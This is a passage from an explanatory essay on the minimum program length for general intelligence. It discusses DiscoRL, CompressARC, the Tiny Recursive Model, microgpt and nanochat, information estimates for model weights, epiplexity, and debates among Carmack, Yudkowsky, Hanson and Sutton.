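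Later systems have changed more of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's line of descendants is. The Hyperagents system can even modify its own procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Both systems still depend on language models that people trained.

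### A learning rule found by gradient descent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and people normally write the rule that turns rewards into changes to its weights. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises the researchers' article in *Nature*, in which they replaced this rule with a neural network and called the result DiscoRL. The rule network receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. It starts with random weights, so the first rule is useless.

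The researchers ran hundreds of agents in parallel, each playing its own game and all using the same rule network. They calculated how a small change to the network's weights would have affected the agents' performance, adjusted the weights accordingly and repeated this many times. The agents also made some predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning to. The discovered rule used these to identify things such as large rewards in the near future.

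One version of DiscoRL learned its rule from 57 Atari games. The researchers used this rule to train new agents in two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A second version learned from all three collections. They tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had seen. According to Oh and colleagues, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing rules on a number of benchmarks, and it improved with more varied training games.

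This is better evidence of generality than one solved puzzle, because the same rule worked in games with very different observations and actions. The program for the rule isn't especially short, however, because it is stored as the weights of a network, while people can write an ordinary reinforcement learning rule as a few equations. The researchers also supplied the design of the agents and the outer learning method, which was gradient descent. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an earlier search in which people supplied the starting rules instead. That search needed 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, or about three days, to improve on them.

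| System | Primitives | Starting code | Test | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOPS | 73 instructions, 5 of them for the tasks | None | Correct answers for up to 30 sizes of each problem | Levin search that reuses earlier solutions |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 mathematical operations | Three empty functions | Accuracy on small learning tasks | Random changes and selection |
| AlphaEvolve | Any programming language | A complete program, possibly trivial | A scoring function from the user | Changes proposed by language models, and selection |
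| Darwin Gödel Machine | Python and a trained language model | A simple coding agent | Programming benchmarks | Agents change their own code, and a fixed procedure picks parents |
| DiscoRL | Neural networks | An agent design and a random rule network | Rewards in many games | Gradient descent on the rule network |

### A computable stand-in for AIXI

The second group of experiments leaves out most of the search through programs. Researchers instead write a small learner and test how much it can learn from little data. MC-AIXI-CTW, whose main paper appeared in 2011, is an early example based on AIXI. Instead of considering every program that could be generating its percepts, as AIXI does, it considers only prediction trees, which use the last few bits of the history to assign a probability to the next bit.

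A tree of depth 1 can ignore the previous bit or make separate predictions after a 0 and after a 1. There are two such trees, counting the one that ignores it. There are 5 trees of depth up to 2, and 458,330 of depth up to 5. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) gives the method for combining them all without listing them. Each point in the largest tree has an estimate P, which is the average of two figures:

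P = ½ · (the estimate if the tree stops here) + ½ · (P after a 0) · (P after a 1).

A computer can calculate the combined prediction of all 458,330 trees from 63 such points by starting at the ends of the branches and working back. Simple trees get more weight, as short programs do in Solomonoff induction. With a maximum depth of 2, for instance, the tree that ignores the past has a weight of one half, and the four others have one eighth each.

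The speed comes from excluding nearly all programs. Suppose a 1 appears after every hundred zeros. A short program with a counter predicts this perfectly, but a tree that uses only the last 20 bits can't distinguish a run of 20 zeros from a run of 99. MC-AIXI-CTW is therefore evidence that one can compute a version of AIXI for a restricted class of worlds, but the claim that AIXI can learn in any computable world doesn't apply to it.

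### ARC puzzles and CompressARC

In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test how well a system learns a new skill from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to another grid. In one puzzle, the solver has to extend a green line until it reaches a wall, then turn it and keep going. In another, the solver has to shrink a large shape and give it the colour of some scattered dots.

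*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) gives the original ARC set as 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for evaluation and 200 kept secret. Chollet wrote at the time that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach them. Memorising the training puzzles doesn't help much, because every puzzle has its own rule.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network of 76,000 weights that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity. If a puzzle has a simple rule, the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with any grid allowed in place of the missing answer, should print the correct answer. A program that applies the rule to every grid should be shorter than one that applies it to the examples and then does something else for the last grid.

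Nobody can search all programs for the shortest, so Liao and Gu use a template with gaps for numbers:

- The first number is a seed that generates some random noise.
- The network turns this noise into a probability for each colour in each cell.
- The second number is another seed, which picks colours that match the known cells.

The second seed needs one bit for a cell whose correct colour has a probability of one half, but only 0.0145 bits if the probability is 0.99. A network that captures the rule therefore needs a shorter seed. The missing grid adds no bits, whatever it contains, so the network can fill it in with its most probable output. The lengths of both seeds change smoothly with the weights, at least approximately, so gradient descent can reduce them. CompressARC runs gradient descent for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

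CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A solver gets two guesses, and one of them must have every cell right. Liao and Gu also trained an ordinary image network, a U-Net, on one puzzle at a time, and it solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles.

Much of the difference must come from the design of the network. Liao and Gu built it by hand so that rotating a puzzle, reflecting it or swapping its colours changes the answer in the same way. They also gave it operations for shifting a picture by one pixel and for carrying a value along a row or column. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, which might partly explain the higher score on those puzzles, even though the network never trained on them. As with OOPS, the people who chose the primitives had seen the kind of problem the primitives would be used to solve.

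CompressARC also probably does not find a short program in the literal sense. Liao and Gu say that the seeds make up most of the program's length, and gradient descent reduces a quantity that includes only the seeds. But the program also needs the network's weights, which are different for every puzzle. At 32 bits each, 76,000 weights take 2.4 million bits, while a puzzle of eight 20 × 20 grids in ten colours takes only about 10,600 bits to write out in full. Unless the weights can be stored far more compactly, the finished program is over 200 times longer than the puzzle it prints. The method predicts missing grids surprisingly well, but its 20% score is better evidence that the training objective works than that the resulting program is short.

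### The Tiny Recursive Model

A small network can do more if it runs many times. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model used two networks with 27 million weights in total and learned from about 1,000 examples. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced it with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with two layers and 7 million weights.

The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as lists of numbers. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes a cycle in which the network updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current draft, and then uses the notes to update the draft. The same two layers perform every step, so repeating the cycle takes more time but doesn't lengthen the program.

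At 32 bits per weight, 7 million weights take 28 megabytes, a little more than Kurzweil's estimate for the design of the human brain. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that it outscored most language models, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% as many weights.

More machinery didn't necessarily help. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) mentions that accuracy on one test fell from 87.4% to 77.6% in a variant with extra sets of notes. Training methods also mattered. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that the model averages its weights during training, which reduces the risk that it simply memorises its few examples.

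| Method | Weights | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search over rules | None | Nothing | 40%, secret puzzles |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20%, public evaluation puzzles |
| HRM | 27 million | About 1,000 examples | 40.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | A small set of puzzles | 45% |

The first row is a reason to read the others with caution. Liao and Gu cite a program that tries out combinations of rules without any learning and solves 40% of the secret puzzles. They also cite a test in which HRM trained only on the puzzles it would have to solve and still scored 31%. The puzzles are similar enough that well-chosen rules, or a little practice on the test itself, are enough to solve many of them.

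Large models have since scored much higher. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has verified ARC-AGI-1 scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the latter in its July 2026 post *Claude Opus 5*. *GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports 98.5% for OpenAI's own model. The small networks remain interesting because they solve nearly half of the puzzles despite their size. Nobody has shown that networks of similar size could solve the rest.

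### Can language models find short programs?

Language models solve many problems by writing code, so they might be able to find short programs that blind search can't reach. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) examines this by giving a model a sequence of data and asking it to write the shortest program it can that prints exactly that sequence. Anyone can check the result by running the program.

The test was extremely hard for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B when the data were real recordings, text or DNA. Smaller models trained for the task compressed artificial data better than existing methods did. The researchers made this data by generating short programs and running them, so they knew that every sequence had a short program in their chosen language. The trained models had also seen many examples of such programs. Nobody knows whether a much shorter program exists for a given stretch of DNA, so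 a model that fails to find one may have missed it, or there may be none to find.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B date from 2024, and language models have become much better at programming since then, so the failure of these two is weak evidence about what a current model could do. Even a perfect score would leave the question of how short a program for general intelligence could be largely unanswered, because the test supplies the exact output that the program must produce, and nobody can write down the exact output of a program for general intelligence.

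### Adding up small solutions

If short programs can solve the Tower of Hanoi, recognise objects and do nearly half of the ARC puzzles, one might try to build general intelligence by collecting enough of them. The collection's length would be at most the sum of its parts, plus a program that decides which part to use. A thousand networks the size of the Tiny Recursive Model would take 28 gigabytes, about 36 times as much as the human genome.

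The total could be far smaller if the parts share enough. DiscoRL gives some reason to hope they do, since one learning rule worked in many games. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives a little more, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot. But both results concern transfer between related tasks, because the DiscoRL agents always had a game with a built-in score and the coding agents always had a programming problem.

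Human-level general intelligence includes handling tasks that nobody prepared for, so a collection of programs that covers a list of tasks doesn't meet the definition, however long the list is. CompressARC has to work out a new rule in every puzzle, but the rule always concerns coloured grids, and its network can't take a sentence as input. Extending it to language or planning would require a different network, and the experiments give no estimate of how many more bits that would take.

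## Code, weights and data in the systems built so far

Unlike CompressARC, a large language model can take a sentence as input, and the same model can translate a letter, write a program or explain a tax rule. It is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Companies train such networks on trillions of tokens of text. The trained network is enormous, but the program that trains it can be very short.

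### How much code it takes to train a language model

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, has spent years shrinking that program. In *nanoGPT*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) put one version at about 600 lines of Python. In 2026 Karpathy published a 243-line version, then cut it to 200, as *The Illustrated MicroGPT* recounts. The 200-line version takes up about 8 kilobytes and uses only libraries that come with Python.

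Karpathy, in *microgpt*, explains how the program works. Its training data are 32,033 first names, and its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker that separates one name from the next. It repeats the following steps 1,000 times:

1. Take one name and predict each letter from the letters before it.
2. Calculate the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct letter, averaged over the name.
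3. Work out, for each of the network's 4,192 weights, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Adjust all the weights slightly to lower the loss.

After about a minute on a laptop, the network can generate plausible new names such as "kamon" and "vialan".

Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency," and his code helps show what he means. Each layer of the network has 12 · n² weights, where n is how many numbers represent a token. His program has one layer and n = 16. Changing these settings to 100 layers and n = 28,900 would give the network a trillion weights and make the program only five characters longer. But training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and on Karpathy's laptop the program performs about 3 million operations a second. At that speed, training the larger network on 10 trillion tokens would take 650 billion years.

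His larger project, nanochat, is fast enough to produce a small chatbot. It has around 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025), and its files total about 330 kilobytes. The code covers every stage from preparing the text to serving a web page for chatting with the model. In October 2025, training a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 12 hours on eight graphics processors. According to a later version of the *nanochat* project page, training a model at GPT-2's level takes two hours and costs $48, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Changing one setting, the number of layers, produces a series of smaller and larger models.

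Unlike microgpt, nanochat relies on PyTorch, a library far longer than nanochat itself. PyTorch matters mainly for speed, since microgpt does the same calculations without it, one number at a time. But if T, the limit on running time, is realistic, PyTorch's fast code has to count towards the program's length, unless it belongs to the reference machine. Whether Python's interpreter counts also depends on the reference machine, and microgpt's 8 kilobytes don't include it.

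Companies that train the largest models also need code to spread the work over thousands of processors and serve millions of users. Karpathy thinks none of this changes the core algorithm. He warns that a few badly chosen settings can waste millions of dollars of computing, so companies run many small experiments before a big one. The settings may fit in a few hundred bytes, but finding them takes a lot of search.

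### An account of one model

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 for anyone to download. The model has about a trillion weights, which take up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each, 250 million times the size of microgpt's code. Rounding them to 4 bits each would still leave half a terabyte.

An account of a model of this size looks roughly like this:

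| Part | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 8 KB for microgpt, 330 KB for nanochat | Programmers |
| Libraries | Much larger than nanochat | Programmers |
| Training text | 21 TB for 10 trillion tokens | The people who wrote it |
| Human feedback | At most 125 KB per million choices | People who compare answers |
| Training environments | Depends on the tasks and tests | Programmers |
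| Weights | 2 TB | Calculated from everything above |
| Software around the model | Depends on the product | Programmers |

The figure for text assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each token takes around 17 bits. Companies also add information when they remove duplicates, filter for quality and decide how much of each kind of text to include.

A network trained only on this text continues documents. To turn it into a chatbot, a company first trains it on written examples of good conversations. Then the model generates its own answers, and a person, another model or a program scores them. A person who chooses the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, the same limit that Turing noticed for rewards and punishments. A million choices supply at most 125 kilobytes. They can still greatly affect the model's behaviour, because they concern what people want, which the training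 text doesn't state directly.

Training environments work in a similar way. In a programming environment, the model tries to solve a problem and a set of tests checks whether it succeeded. The result may be a single bit, but the tests can be long, and somebody has to write them or choose where to get them. The tests, including any faults in them, are part of the specification.

### Why the weights are not a separate design

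The weights follow from the code, the data, the settings and the random numbers that the program uses. Karpathy's *microgpt.py* (2026) sets the random seed to 42 near the top, so the same "random" numbers come out on every run. Anyone who runs the program on the same names, with the same version of Python, should get the same 4,192 weights.

Python stores each weight in 8 bytes, so the weights take up about 34 kilobytes. But the conditional complexity of the weights given the file of names is at most the 8 kilobytes of the program. A complete recipe, which can't rely on the file, needs to include only the 1,000 names used in the 1,000 steps. These contain about 7,100 tokens, counting the end of each name, and a token from a list of 27 takes at most about 4.75 bits. The names therefore fit in about 4 kilobytes, which brings the recipe to roughly 12 kilobytes.

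The same reasoning applies to a trillion weights, under two conditions. To repeat the training exactly, the processors must add numbers in a fixed order, because thousands of them may otherwise use a different order each time and produce different rounding errors. Feedback from people must also count as data. A few hundred kilobytes of code plus the libraries would then be enough to reproduce 2 terabytes of weights from the data. Without the data, the shortest known description is either the weights themselves or a compressed copy of the text, both of which are huge.

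The length of a language model therefore depends heavily on T. A program can be very short if it has time to train and the training text it receives doesn't count toward its length. Training a trillion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, or almost two years on a computer that does 10^18 a second. A program that has to answer a question within a minute must include the trained weights, which make it 2 terabytes long. A company that distributes the weights saves its users the two years of training, but the program they receive is much longer.

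The code contains almost nothing about the skill that the network learns. Karpathy points out that one can replace the names with cities, Pokémon or short poems without changing the rest of the program. The training code resembles a universal Turing machine in this way, since one cannot tell from the machine's size which programs run on it. Unlike the machine, the training code finds a useful program from examples, and it does so in a practical amount of time.

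### How much a model absorbs from its data

Two terabytes is a poor measure of what a network has learned, because many of the bits may be left over from its random starting weights or make no difference to its predictions. Kolmogorov complexity, on the other hand, can understate what a network has learned. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, needed only the rules and a learning algorithm, so its weights have a low Kolmogorov complexity. Yet they take up about 300 megabytes by one rough estimate and contain a great deal about chess that isn't obvious from the rules.

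Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure for learners with limited time. They consider every program that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

length(P) + the average number of bits needed to write down X using P's predictions.

The first part, the length of the best program, is the epiplexity of the data. The second part is whatever still looks random to a predictor with that much time. A sequence of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a short one that gives each side a 50% chance. A string of a trillion zeros also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts all of it.

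Nobody can search through all these programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the length from a training run. In their scheme, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first token with a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable tokens, so a token with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Both then train their networks on that token, which keeps the networks identical, and go on to the next. By the end, the receiver has all the data and a trained network. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses, which is the area under the loss curve.

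If the receiver had owned the trained network from the beginning, every token would have cost only the final loss. The difference is an estimate of the information in the network:

absorbed ≈ the sum, over all training tokens, of (the loss at that point − the final loss).

In microgpt, the loss falls from about 3.3 to 2.37. Those figures use natural logarithms, so the improvement is 0.93 × 1.44, or about 1.34 bits per token. If the loss fell in a straight line over the 7,100 tokens, the area above the final loss would be a triangle:

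½ × 1.34 × 7,100 ≈ 4,800 bits,

or 600 bytes. If the loss fell quickly at first, say by a factor of e every 100 steps, the area would be only about 950 bits. Stored at 2 bytes each, the weights take up 67,000 bits, so even the higher estimate is about 7% of the space they occupy.

For large models, researchers have found that the loss roughly follows

E + (N/N₀)^(−α) + (D/D₀)^(−β),

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. During a training run only the last term changes, so the other two cancel when one subtracts the final loss. Adding up what remains gives

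β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted values of about 0.28 for β and 411 for D₀^β. With 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 5 × 10^11 bits, or 66 gigabytes. That is 3% of the 2 terabytes, or about half a bit per weight. This result extrapolates far beyond the older, smaller models used for the fit, so it is useful only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

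The estimate is probably too high. Finzi and colleagues compared it with a stricter method, in which a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and the code records only the differences between their predictions. The simpler method usually gave an estimate several times larger. They also acknowledge that the simpler method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. But even a fifth of 66 gigabytes is 17 times the size of the human genome. A language model learns facts about chemistry, celebrities and thousands of towns, and much of this may have little to do with general intelligence.

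Measured epiplexity also depends on the kind of data. It was higher for ordinary web text than for chess games, and lowest for small colour images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail about individual pixels.

Even the order of the data mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games with the position first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out which moves could have led to the position. The models trained with the position first absorbed more information and were later better at judging which side was ahead, but the two groups did equally well on chess puzzles.

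### When a short program takes too long

Another of their experiments shows why a learner may need a long program even when a short one exists. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible update rules, so 8 bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues applied rules to random rows of 64 cells for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

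The models almost immediately learned the simple repeating pattern that rule 15 produces. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54, they kept improving slowly and absorbed a lot of information. All three rules can be described in 8 bits, so the differences come from how hard it is to predict the result without computing every step.

The researchers then compared two models for predicting rule 54. One had to give the final row directly, while the other could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and it absorbed more information as computing power increased. It was probably learning about the shapes that appear in the pattern and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly became better, and the estimated length of the best program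 dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step model had probably learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly.

Could human-level intelligence have a short program that becomes accessible in the same way? They think much simpler programs might model natural data, for instance by simulating physics from basic laws, but expect that no physical observer could carry out the computation. Within realistic limits on computation, they expect an observer with more computing power to find more structure in text or images, which makes the best program longer.

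Proving that a long program is necessary is much harder. Finzi and colleagues prove that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, then some n-bit data has epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. For 10^14 bits of data, log₂ n is only about 47. Unlike Legg's theorem, this bound applies to programs with limited time, but it is far too weak to explain why a program would need gigabytes.

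### Carmack, AlphaGo Zero and the bitter lesson

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, predicted in a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman that the code for general intelligence would be tens of thousands of lines long, not millions, and that one person could conceivably write it. At microgpt's 40 bytes per line, 30,000 lines would take 1.2 megabytes. Nanochat has about 8,000 lines, not counting libraries, so Carmack's estimate looks reasonable or even generous if larger versions of today's methods are enough. (Microgpt is well below the thousand lines that Nielsen thought would be too few.) But Carmack's estimate is a judgement about the length of the code, and it leaves out the weights and the data.

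Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a similar disagreement in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go. Earlier versions had studied games by human experts. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and played against itself, and after three days it was better than any human player. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and the program had become both simpler and stronger. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence that a better general design can be worth more than a large store of specialised knowledge.

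Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and doubted that it was the last one needed. In his experience, people solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of actual broad, capable systems, and that a single program for one game provided very little.

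Go was also an unusually favourable case. Its rules are short and determine exactly who has won, so the program could generate as many games as needed and score them without help. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero isn't a general AI, but he asked why knowledge that took people centuries to accumulate should be a serious obstacle to a machine that can learn so quickly.

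Language models are much closer to the broad systems Hanson wanted to look at, and they give both sides some support. The learning code is short, and Karpathy says the basic design has changed little since GPT-2, which had 1.6 billion weights. This favours Yudkowsky. But the trained models are enormously complex, as Hanson expected of any broad system, although nobody had to write that complexity by hand. They also depend on a vast amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. The knowledge that people accumulated over centuries was therefore extremely valuable, but the models acquired it from training data rather than from hand-written code.

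Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued for this division of labour in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly tried to build in human knowledge, and that general methods using more computing power had eventually done better. He thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, so he wanted to build in only the methods that can discover them. He was comparing approaches to research by their long-run results, and didn't estimate how short those methods could be.

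Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording made a related argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can train a network to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights that contain knowledge about many kinds of objects and scenes. They argue that the training code is therefore far easier to understand than the network it produces, and they suspect the same is true of the rules by which brains develop and learn. If so, a program that is competent in many areas may have no short description that people could understand, even though a short program can produce it.

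Their argument is consistent with the low conditional complexity of the weights. The code and the training images together specify the finished network completely, but reading the code doesn't show how the network distinguishes a wolf from a husky. Researchers can often shrink a trained network by a factor of ten or more without losing much accuracy, so the task requires less complexity than the number of weights suggests. But they usually have to train the large network first, because nobody knows a reliable way to find the small one directly.

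### What the surrounding software adds

The weights need a program to run them, and that program can be small. One winner of the 2024 International Obfuscated C Code Contest is a short C program that runs a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. For harder tasks, developers use a more complex program, called a harness, which selects the model's input, stores its notes and carries out the actions specified in its output.

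A good harness can raise a model's score a lot. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench Verified by changing only its harness, without changing the model's weights.

The extra software would add little to the system's total length. Even a million lines at 40 bytes each would take up 40 megabytes, a fifty-thousandth of the space needed for a trillion weights. But an upper bound on L based on the higher score still has to include that software as well as the model. A low score doesn't prove that the weights lack an ability, since a better harness might bring it out.

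### Code written by AI

Programmers used to write nearly all the code in such a system, but language models now write part of it, which makes the number of lines a worse measure of what people contribute. Suppose a programmer types a 50-word request and a model turns it into a thousand lines of working code, or about 40 kilobytes. Someone who already has the model could regenerate those lines from the request, the settings and the random seed, which take only a few hundred bytes. Ten rounds of corrections would add perhaps a few kilobytes more. The rest of the information comes from the model's weights, and therefore largely from code that other people wrote earlier. The programmer still has to decide what the new code should do and whether it does it, and both decisions belong to the specification.
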